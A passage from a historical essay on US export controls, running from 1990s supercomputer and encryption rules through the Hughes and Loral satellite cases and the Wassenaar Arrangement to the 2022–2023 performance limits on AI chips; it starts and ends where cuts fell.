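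In this case the companies' information was accurate and technical experts in the government agreed with it, but the President's reports did not mention how powerful clusters had become. GAO thought including this would have revealed the controls were ineffective, which may be a slight overstatement because a cluster is a poor substitute for some purposes. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said building a cluster was easier than running it, since without a vendor's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The House Select Committee (1999) that investigated technology transfers to China also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated how much time and effort adapting major defense programs to clusters would take. But overcoming these difficulties mostly took time and skilled labor, which China and India had.

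In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he kept them because the 1998 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements. The group of governments that succeeded CoCom replaced MTOPS in December 2005 with adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in 2006. The new formula counted only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave extra weight to the vector processors in specialized supercomputers. This kept ordinary machines below the limit longer, but it left out the calculations on shorter numbers that later became central to AI and to the limits on AI chips.

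### Encryption moves to the Commerce list

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption products as munitions, mainly because the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to be able to read foreign communications. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

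In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. In his order, he said that exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that courts could not review whether such products were available abroad without exposing secrets. Encryption makers thus lost the main argument available to exporters of other goods. For two years they could export 56-bit products only if they gave the government a plan for developing key recovery, which would let investigators obtain a user's key. They had to show progress every six months to keep the permission.

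Few customers wanted a product with a built-in way for the American government to read their messages, and foreign companies offered products without one. The government dropped the requirement for these plans at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to nongovernment customers in almost every country outside tier 4, after one technical review of each product.

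For the review, a company had to describe the encryption algorithms, the key lengths, and how the product managed keys and processed data before and after encryption. If the company had invented its own algorithm, it also had to supply the source code. It sent a copy of its submission to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA is based, so the information reached people who could understand it, which was often not true of other company filings. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that Commerce sent only 10 of the 5,370 classification requests it processed in 2005 to the State and Defense departments.

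Companies also had to report many of their foreign sales of stronger products twice a year. Each report listed the distributor or direct customer and the quantity. It included a distributor's final customers only if the company had collected their names anyway, and it left out free, anonymous downloads. The government could learn which products a foreign bank or telephone company had probably bought, but much less about individuals or small groups. Nobody outside the government can say how much the NSA learned from the reviews and sales reports. The reviews were probably more valuable, because they could reveal how a product worked before it spread.

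### Bernstein v. United States

These rules were written with companies in mind, but students and professors also wrote encryption software. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The department said he did, and in 1995 he sued, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

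The move to the Commerce list did not solve his problem. Commerce exempted most published software from its controls, but the new rules excluded encryption software from that exemption. They did exempt printed books, so anyone could mail a book of encryption code to Germany, where a reader could type it in or scan it. Putting the same text on the internet required a license.

The trial court sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the government was requiring them to get permission before publishing. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse. The rules set no firm deadline for a case that reached the President, and courts could not meaningfully review a refusal. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for operating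 a computer, and that the government was controlling that use.

The appeals court withdrew this decision in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel, so it did not become a lasting precedent. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the trial court dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. Supporters of open AI models now make a similar First Amendment argument about model weights.

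Under the January 2000 rules, an author could publish encryption source code without a review or a license by emailing the government a copy or the web address where it would appear. The author did not have to wait for an answer or find out who downloaded the code. The emails gave officials a list of published programs but no information about their users, and officials could have found much of the list with a search engine. In 2021 BIS dropped the email requirement for code that uses only standard cryptography.

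## 1996 to 2014: satellite launches in China and the Cox Report

A company can guard a satellite abroad much more easily than it can guard software. In the 1990s, American companies sent satellites to China for launch, and Defense Department monitors usually went along to keep Chinese engineers from learning too much. The worst problems came after rockets exploded and American engineers helped work out why.

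### Why advice on a failed launch matters

The Reagan administration decided in 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. Chinese launches were cheap, and the American manufacturer Hughes wanted an alternative to Arianespace, the European launch company. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended these exports but let the President waive the suspension in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, according to *China* (Kan 2003), a study for Congress.

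China's Long March rockets were developed from its ballistic missiles. Its CSS-4 intercontinental missile also served as the booster for several Long March models. The CIA compared satellite rockets with intercontinental missiles in 11 categories of technology. Six were the same, including engines and propellants, and four were similar, including guidance. Only the warhead was unique to missiles.

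An American engineer who explains why a satellite rocket failed may also be explaining how to prevent a missile from failing. The most useful lesson may be a method, such as how to calculate the forces on a rocket or trace a fault from flight data, because Chinese engineers could apply it to missiles the American had never seen. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists objected that Long March rockets were longer than the CSS-4 missile and had bigger nose cones, so they faced different stresses. His objection applies more to advice about nose cones than to general methods of diagnosis and quality control.

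### Hughes and the nose cone

In December 1992, a Long March 2E exploded about 48 seconds after liftoff, destroying Optus B2, a Hughes satellite. Hughes engineers concluded that the fairing, the nose section that covers the satellite, had collapsed. The rocket's Chinese designer disagreed. A consultant who represented Hughes in China advised that it would be better for business to "let our Chinese friends off the hook". In August 1993, Hughes and its Chinese partner issued a joint statement that named no cause, and Hughes did not mention the fairing when it briefed the next launch's insurers. Meanwhile, Hughes pressed the Chinese to strengthen the fairing, but they mainly added rivets.

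The same model exploded in January 1995 while carrying another Hughes satellite, Apstar-2. By then the Commerce Department licensed many commercial satellites, but the State Department still controlled technical help with rockets. Hughes's export staff knew this, and a Commerce licensing officer had told them that nearly all the data China wanted would need a State license. Hughes nevertheless asked Commerce to approve the release of its findings. A Commerce official approved it without consulting State or Defense. He later said he had assumed the fairing was part of the satellite, and acknowledged that the decision was a mistake.

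Hughes gave Commerce its final report in August 1995, but Commerce lacked authority over Hughes's advice to China and did not pass it on to the experts who could judge it. Defense did not get the documents until July 1998. It then concluded that Hughes had shown China how to correct serious flaws in its calculations of the forces on the fairing, although this had probably not changed the military balance.

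### Loral's review committee

On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral, tipped over at liftoff and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. China reported six deaths, but other estimates put the toll at about 100. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state launch company, blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for Chinese launch failures and demanded an independent review of this explanation before covering more launches.

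China Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts. When Loral's security committee discussed the plan on April 11, an outside member recommended that any report go to the State Department before it went to China. The others agreed, but the committee didn't assign anyone to tell Lim.

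The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing. At the first meeting, a Loral manager told the reviewers that the company had no license for the review, but that they could ask questions and discuss public information. This advice was wrong, because under the State Department's rules even public information can require a license when an expert provides it as part of technical help with a rocket.

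The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation, which accounted for only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They suggested that the fault might be in another part of the guidance system, the follow-up frame, and recommended tests and stricter quality control. Loral faxed a draft of their report to China Great Wall on May 7. On May 10, Loral's export control manager told the engineer handling the report that it could not go out without State Department approval. Loral faxed the final version later that day. Ten days later, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame, and they eventually traced the failure to it.

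### The disclosure and the settlements

A Defense Department analyst read about the report in the trade newspaper *Space News* and called Loral in mid-May to ask about its license. The next day the export control manager told Defense officials, apparently believing it was true, that the report had not gone to China. The engineer admitted on May 20 that he had sent it. Loral later maintained that it had notified the government as soon as its executives learned what had happened. It made its formal disclosure on June 17, after the State Department had written to the company about possible serious violations.

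Loral acknowledged that failing to seek approval was a serious mistake, but said that the harm "appears to have been minimal". It did not explain why the engineer had sent the report, and it omitted evidence that its managers knew the rules. Around the time of the crash, the State Department had sent Loral licenses for two other launches that expressly excluded failure analysis. On April 3, Loral had proposed that its staff would neither comment nor ask questions in such investigations. Hughes made its own disclosure, in which it concluded that its employees had exported nothing without authorization.

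The disclosures gave officials the documents they needed to assess the harm, but the agencies reached different conclusions:

| Assessment | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The report revealed no significant missile technology |
| Defense, August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm; the reviewers very likely led China to the true fault |
| State, March 1997 | The advice could significantly improve the production and reliability of the guidance system |
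| Defense's technology security office, May 1997 | A serious violation, likely to make China's rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team, 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner; its exposure to Western methods of diagnosis was the greatest concern |

The agencies disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The CIA looked only for missile technology that raised proliferation concerns, while the others also considered what Chinese engineers could learn about finding faults. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 through 2002. American help may have contributed to this record, but Chinese engineers were also investigating their own failures and would probably have improved their rockets anyway.

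Disclosure probably limited the damage, because the government stopped a further round of meetings planned for June, but the government could not recover what Loral had already sent. In such cases, a company's report after the fact is useful mainly for stopping further transfers, establishing what happened and setting a penalty. Officials still have to check the report for omissions.

In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement without admitting or denying the charges. Of that, $14 million was a fine, and Loral committed the rest to its own export compliance. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. In December 2002 the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations. Kan quotes the department's complaint that, "unlike Loral", the two companies had failed to recognize how serious the violations were.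 They settled for $32 million in March 2003 and acknowledged that helping a launch company could aid missile development. Loral's cooperation may have reduced its penalty, but the charges against Hughes covered seven satellite projects, so the two sums are not directly comparable.

Lockheed Martin settled a related case for $13 million in 2000. It had submitted a 50-page assessment of a Chinese rocket motor to the Defense Department, which blacked out all but five pages. According to the State Department, the company had already sent ten unedited copies to its Hong Kong customer, which was partly owned by a Chinese state company, and had not told the Defense Department.

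### The Cox Report

In April 1998, *The New York Times* revealed the criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. The story was highly controversial politically because President Clinton had overruled his secretary of state in 1996 and moved the licensing of commercial satellites from State to Commerce. In February 1998 he had also issued a waiver for another Loral satellite, although the Justice Department had warned that the waiver could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. The head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly concluded that the allegations against the chairman probably did not merit an investigation.

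In June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, led by Representative Christopher Cox. The committee also examined high-performance computers, machine tools and nuclear weapons laboratories. All nine members approved the classified report. The declassified version, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), became known as the Cox Report.

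The committee concluded that Loral and Hughes had deliberately acted without the required license in 1996, and that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles. It cleared a third company, Motorola, of helping China design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket. Some critics had feared that China would adapt the device for warheads. The committee also wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful computers unless China allowed effective inspections, including surprise visits. It proposed a deadline, which the White House opposed as arbitrary.

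In its most alarming finding, the Select Committee said that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It also judged that China could deploy more than 1,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by 2015 if it aggressively developed missiles with multiple warheads.

Alastair Iain Johnston, W. K. H. Panofsky, Lewis Franklin and colleagues published a critique of the Cox Report at Stanford University. Johnston examined problems of fact, evidence and inference in the report's account of Chinese government and policy. Panofsky challenged its allegations about stolen nuclear secrets, and Franklin challenged those about missile and space technology. The Chinese government also rejected the findings, saying that rockets with the same type of fairing had flown successfully without reinforcement.

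Other official assessments supported some of the committee's concerns but were more cautious. In April 1999, American intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained secret nuclear weapons information, but judged that it already had the technical ability to put multiple warheads on its existing intercontinental missile and that American secrets could help mainly with a future mobile missile. The committee thought China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for its planned mobile missile, while the 1998 interagency team considered that system an unlikely candidate. China's deployed missiles did not use fairings.

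The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999) took a similar middle position. It found no evidence that China had put American technology into its deployed intercontinental missiles, and concluded that help from other foreign sources was probably more important. But it found that information from the launch campaigns enabled China to improve its missiles. There is therefore good evidence that the companies gave useful advice without proper permission, but much weaker evidence that this advice made any particular missile more dangerous.

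### Back to the arms list

In October 1998, before either report came out, Congress passed a law that returned commercial satellites to the Munitions List from March 1999, putting them under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The law required a separate license for investigating a failed launch, closing the gap in the rules that had led to the Hughes and Loral cases. But it applied arms rules to satellite sales worldwide, although the scandal concerned China. Allied countries were exempt from only some of the additional restrictions.

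The Satellite Industry Association reported that American manufacturers' share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000, while European makers gained. It estimated that California alone had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue. The association represented companies that wanted the rules relaxed, and it began its comparison in a year when the American share was unusually high. But its figures imply that American and European makers together received about 25 orders in 1997 and 29 in 2000, so shrinking demand cannot explain the Americans' losses up to 2000.

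The weak market may explain much of what happened next. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and Boeing reported that the industry had too much capacity. Kan also cites a 2001 GAO finding that State and Commerce took about equally long to review licenses, so slow processing at State was probably not the whole problem. Customers may have worried more about whether the government would grant a license at all. In 1999 it refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system to a consortium with Chinese military ties, and the consortium dropped Hughes. From September 2001, sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan blocked satellite exports to China regardless of which department licensed them.

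The rules also gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts, since a single controlled component could let Washington block a launch in China. The French-led manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", and China began launching them in 2007. For these sales, the controls cost American suppliers business and did not keep the satellites off Chinese rockets, but they did keep American engineers out of the launch campaigns.

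In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded, in a study Congress had requested, that most commercial communications satellites could return to the Commerce list without harming national security. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Star Fighters*, they asked Congress to let the President decide the status of satellites again and to let the Pentagon monitor particular exports where necessary. Congress restored the President's authority in a law signed in January 2013, and new rules moved most of these satellites to the Commerce list in 2014. The law kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there.

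## 1994 to 2021: the Wassenaar Arrangement, catch-all rules and the search for emerging technologies

When Thales Alenia Space sold China satellites without American parts, the United States had no formal way to stop the sale. During the Cold War it could have used its veto in CoCom, but CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve the group because the Cold War was over. CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, before its members had settled on a replacement, so each government kept applying the old lists on its own.

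The replacement was named after Wassenaar, the Dutch town where much of it was negotiated. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, Russia and four other formerly communist countries joined the talks in September 1995, and 33 founding members agreed on the basic document in July 1996. The arrangement now has 42 members. China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members still had doubts about its proliferation record.

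### What members tell each other

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of dual-use items and another of munitions. Under the Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), each government alone decides whether to approve a sale, and one member's refusal doesn't bind the others. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it must tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, by which time the goods may already have left.

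For most listed items, governments report their refusals only as totals, twice a year, so one government may approve a sale without knowing that another refused it. For the more sensitive items, governments are expected to report each refusal individually within 60 days. They also report the licenses they grant for these items, but as totals, twice a year. The suggested contents are the item, the quantity and the destination country. Such a report could show that a country was buying many precision machine tools, but not which factories had them.

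The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear exports. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress, its members had agreed to report export refusals and not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused in one country could not simply order from another. The study predicted that agreement on conventional military technology would be much harder to reach, because governments disagreed about what to control and why.

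American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the US government denied nearly half of the license applications to export machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine writes for an industry that was losing these orders, and the American and European applications may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that many of the American refusals did little more than make Chinese buyers switch suppliers.

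### Russia's veto and the national lists

The Arrangement did keep one veto, since every change to the lists needs the consent of all members. Russia has used it to block new entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 commentary from a Washington research institute, notes that the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member and that any decision to do so would require Russia's own vote.

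Wassenaar members still make some changes to the lists. In December 2025 they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But they have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. SIPRI (2026), the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a growing number of governments have adopted the blocked controls on their own. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Japan and others put controls on quantum computers, advanced semiconductor technology or both. That September, BIS began to allow license-free exports of 24 such technologies to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first, though not for every technology.

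Goods move freely between European Union member states, so a company could avoid France's national list, for example, by sending an item to a member state that did not control it and exporting it from there. The Commission wanted a single list, but EU law ties the common list to internationally agreed controls, and Russia was blocking agreement. Member states got around this in May 2025 by informing the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites these commitments as grounds for adding the items to the EU list. The change took effect that November.

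Russia has not stopped its opponents from controlling the items they most wanted to control. But its veto means that they introduce these controls at different times and in different wording, and that countries which simply copy the Wassenaar list don't adopt them. SIPRI also points to weakening American interest. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, where much of the technical discussion behind the national lists had taken place.

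### Catch-all rules after Iraq

Even a list that every supplier applied would miss ordinary goods. Since the early 1980s, the United States had tried to address this with a catch-all rule for nuclear uses. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), written by a Commerce Department official, describes how this discovery led to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the catch-all approach to those weapons.

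President George H. W. Bush announced the initiative on December 13, 1990, after critics attacked his November veto of an export bill. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* describes the original plan, under which companies would need a license for any goods sent to a publicly listed entity involved in proliferation. Bush also revealed in the announcement that he had approved a supercomputer for a Brazilian aircraft company. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* notes that this company had a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles. The Wisconsin Project campaigned for stricter controls, but its example shows that officials could have the relevant facts and still approve a sale.

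The catch-all rules required exporters to apply for a license if they knew, or had reason to believe, that an item was for the weapons the rules covered. This gave exporters much of the work of identifying buyers of concern, which would have stayed with the government if it had published a list of them. Exporters objected that they did not know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with a published list of red flags and the process behind today's is-informed letters.

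According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, and over 95 percent of American exports were items not on the control list. Most of the decline came from the removal of Cold War controls. But for the great majority of sales, the only person who would ask about the end use now worked for the company that wanted to make the sale.

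The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies had given the government important leads about illegitimate buyers, and thought they might supply more if officials shared more information with them. But it also noted that publishing the names of suspect buyers could expose intelligence sources, spoil an investigation, or damage an innocent firm if the suspicion was wrong. One of its options for reducing the burden on industry was to abolish the knowledge tests, which would have left exporters with only the published lists to check.

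A catch-all rule works well when companies report their suspicions, as the British forges did in the supergun case, but if a company misstates the end use, as Matrix Churchill did, the rule mainly gives the government grounds to punish it afterward.

### The duty to notify in the European Union

The EU included a catch-all rule for weapons of mass destruction in its first common dual-use regulation, in 1994. In 2000 it added military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The current law, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021. It requires a license for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities have informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for one of these purposes:

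- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- military equipment, or its production, in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

An exporter who is already aware of such a purpose must notify the national authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a license. American law instead requires the exporter to apply for a license directly. The EU duty applies only to exporters who are aware of the forbidden use, although member states may pass laws extending it to those with grounds for suspecting one. It also covers only goods that the exporter proposes to export, so a company that grows uneasy and drops the order probably has no duty under this article to report the buyer, who can then try another supplier.

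The 2021 regulation added a similar rule for cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to covertly monitor people through their computers and phones. An exporter must notify the authority if its own checks reveal that an unlisted item is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The word "aware" causes some difficulty here too, because a company that checks poorly will have less to report.

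### Intrusion software

Governments had first tried to control such surveillance tools through the Wassenaar list. In December 2013, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to repressive governments, members agreed on an entry for "intrusion software". They defined it as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out external instructions.

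The entry covered the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. The intended target was the control center that a spyware company sells to a police force. The entry did not cover intrusion software itself. Covering it would have made every infected computer that crossed a border an illegal export.

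The EU adopted the control at the end of 2014 with little public argument. In May 2015 BIS proposed much stricter American rules. They would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker.

Security researchers objected that defenders use the same methods as attackers. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that exploits it, and companies hire testers to break into their own networks with tools built for that purpose. An engineer in California who explained a new exploit to a colleague in London, or to an Indian colleague at the next desk, might be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The exclusion for published information would not help much, because responsible researchers tell the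 software's maker privately and keep the details secret until there is a fix. The information is therefore still unpublished when they most need to share it. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licenses.

BIS received almost 300 comments and did not adopt the proposal. The US government then renegotiated the text at Wassenaar, and in December 2017 members agreed to exclude technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the software entry from tools that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software to tools that command and control it. BIS issued US rules based on the revised text in October 2021. These let companies export to most customers without a license but generally require one for government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

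Many commenters had a commercial interest in weaker rules. But anyone with technical training could check their main claim by comparing the definition with what security teams do every day, and other governments accepted the claim. Wassenaar discussions are confidential, so researchers saw the wording only after diplomats from some forty countries had agreed on it. If the negotiators had published a draft, they could probably have heard the same objections before 2013.

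### The search for emerging technologies

The United States, meanwhile, went many years without a permanent export control law. The Export Administration Act of 1979 first expired in 1989 and lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate passed a replacement by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but it never became law. In August 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiration date, as part of the annual defense bill.

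The Act requires several departments to work together on a continuing search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed each technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. They must also let the public comment. Designation also brings a technology under the government's review of foreign investments, so it can affect who may buy shares in a start-up as well as where the start-up may sell.

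In November 2018 BIS published a request for comment that named 14 fields, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and AI. It listed 11 examples under AI, among them neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and AI chips. BIS asked how to define emerging technologies, how developed they were in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American leadership. It said it did not intend to extend controls to fundamental research.

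Technology companies and their trade associations mostly answered that the fields were far too broad. They pointed out that researchers around the world published their AI methods openly and that foreign competitors had the same tools, and warned that unilateral US controls would push research and customers elsewhere. Many asked BIS to control only narrow items with a clear military use, and only together with allies. In 2020, when BIS asked about foundational technologies, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly argued that performance-based limits would work badly for AI, because the same system could be harmless or dangerous depending on the user. They suggested building checks into software and hardware on who was using the technology and for what.

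The companies' opposition to broad controls was predictable, since they would have lost sales, but they were largely right about how open AI research was in 2018. BIS most needed to know which capabilities mattered to a foreign military and which of those only American firms had. The companies' answers were less useful on this, because a company had little reason to volunteer such information about its own products in a public comment.

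BIS also faced a problem that the Militarily Critical Technologies List had failed to solve forty years earlier. "Natural language processing" is a field of research, and there was no accepted technical parameter for controlling one. The Act's tests made a broad control hard to justify, and BIS preferred to work through Wassenaar and the other multilateral groups, which took years. In October 2020, for example, it added controls on six emerging technologies, including suborbital spacecraft, that Wassenaar members had agreed on in December 2019.

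The one AI control from this period that BIS imposed alone was extremely narrow. In January 2020 it began requiring a license to send certain software for analyzing satellite and aerial images anywhere except Canada. The rule covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to images, and only if it did all of the following:

1. gave the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle, in the images;
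2. adjusted those examples to a standard scale, color and rotation;
3. trained the network to detect the object from them;
4. used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching patterns of rotation.

Such a program has obvious military value, since it could search large areas for missile launchers. But the rule covered only programs with all four features, so a developer could avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface, and a skilled user could assemble much the same process from free software. BIS made the control temporary while it sought agreement from other countries, and then renewed it.

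### China's Export Control Law

China was building a comparable system. Its Export Control Law of 2020 brought dual-use items, military products and nuclear goods under one framework, and regulations issued in 2024 set detailed rules for dual-use items. According to SIPRI, the law also applies to foreign companies that reexport Chinese items or products containing them, a practice China had long criticized in American law. Companies now have to inform the Chinese government as well. European importers of controlled minerals have complained that license applications require them to explain how they will use the material and sometimes to supply photographs of their production lines.

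## 2022 to early 2026: performance limits on AI chips

By 2022 BIS had spent almost four years trying to identify emerging technologies and still had no usable way to define AI for a control list. Chips were much easier to define. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized processors working together, and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, designed most of the best ones on the market. Both published how many operations each chip could perform per second and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. BIS could write these figures into a rule, as it had done for computers in the 1990s.

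### Nvidia's letter

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. It did so in an is-informed letter, which BIS rarely used, according to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing power and connection speed. Officials cited the risk that military users would get the chips.

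BIS had not announced the letter, so the public learned of it from Nvidia, which reported it in a securities filing on August 31. Listed companies must tell investors about events that could seriously affect their business. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia expected to lose up to $400 million in sales and that AMD had disclosed new restrictions the same day.

The letter also applied to technology for supporting or developing the chips, according to the filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. Nvidia did some of that work in China and warned that it might have to move it. Within days the government allowed the company to finish developing the H100 and to keep filling orders through Hong Kong for a year. This suggests that officials sent the letter before they had fully worked out how it would affect Nvidia's own operations.

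### The October 2022 rule

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule for China, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, and took public comments only afterward. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and monitor its citizens. It would review most license applications with a presumption of denial.

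BIS explained a related restriction on help for Chinese chip factories by saying that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were for a forbidden use. Unlike a catch-all rule, a limit on the chip itself applies even if the exporter knows nothing about the customer.

A chip needed a license if it reached both of these limits:

- a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second, counting data in both directions, to and from chips other than ordinary working memory;
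- processing power of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation.

A chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Unlike the 2006 formula for computers, this measure counts the calculations on short numbers that make up most of AI training. BIS included connection speed because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle.

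For both limits, BIS used the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. BIS again relied on the manufacturer's own figures, but here the manufacturer had little reason to understate them, because customers in other countries read the same brochures.

The same rule required a license for many items if the exporter knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer by the combined computing power of all the machines within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling. This definition covered clusters of ordinary machines, which the limits in the 1990s had not.

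Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. That put the chip 4 percent above the processing limit and exactly at the connection limit. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the limit, but Nvidia said that buyers could not program the A800 to go faster. The H800 was a version of the much more powerful H100, with its connection speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

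Nvidia described these changes openly, and the chips were legal. Engineers could partly make up for the slower connections by arranging training so that chips exchanged less data. BIS later said it needed to tighten the limits because chips below them were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Officials had known exactly what the chips could do but had chosen a limit that Nvidia could easily stay under.

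Because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, controls only on goods shipped from the United States would have achieved little. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad needs an American license if it reaches the limits, if its maker used certain American technology or software or a plant based on them, and if the exporter knows it is going to China or into a computer bound for China. Nearly every advanced chip factory meets the technology condition. Contract manufacturers also have to find out what they are making for other companies. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required a manufacturer to presume that an advanced processor it makes for a customer is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved company vouches for it or the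 manufacturer can show that it has too few transistors.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test but kept the processing limit, which ended the legal sale of the A800 and H800. It renamed the limit total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density. The rule was due to take effect on November 16, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's most powerful data-center chips.

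The formulas are:

- TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)
- Performance density = TPP ÷ (chip area in square millimeters)

The 2 is there because data sheets usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so anyone using a data sheet can multiply the advertised number of operations by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The maker must leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. The area includes only parts made with the kind of transistor used in chips since about the 16-nanometer generation.

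BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, but its density would still have been about 6, because performance and area would have shrunk by the same factor.

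The control list now has two levels:

| Level | A data-center chip falls here if it has |
|---|---|
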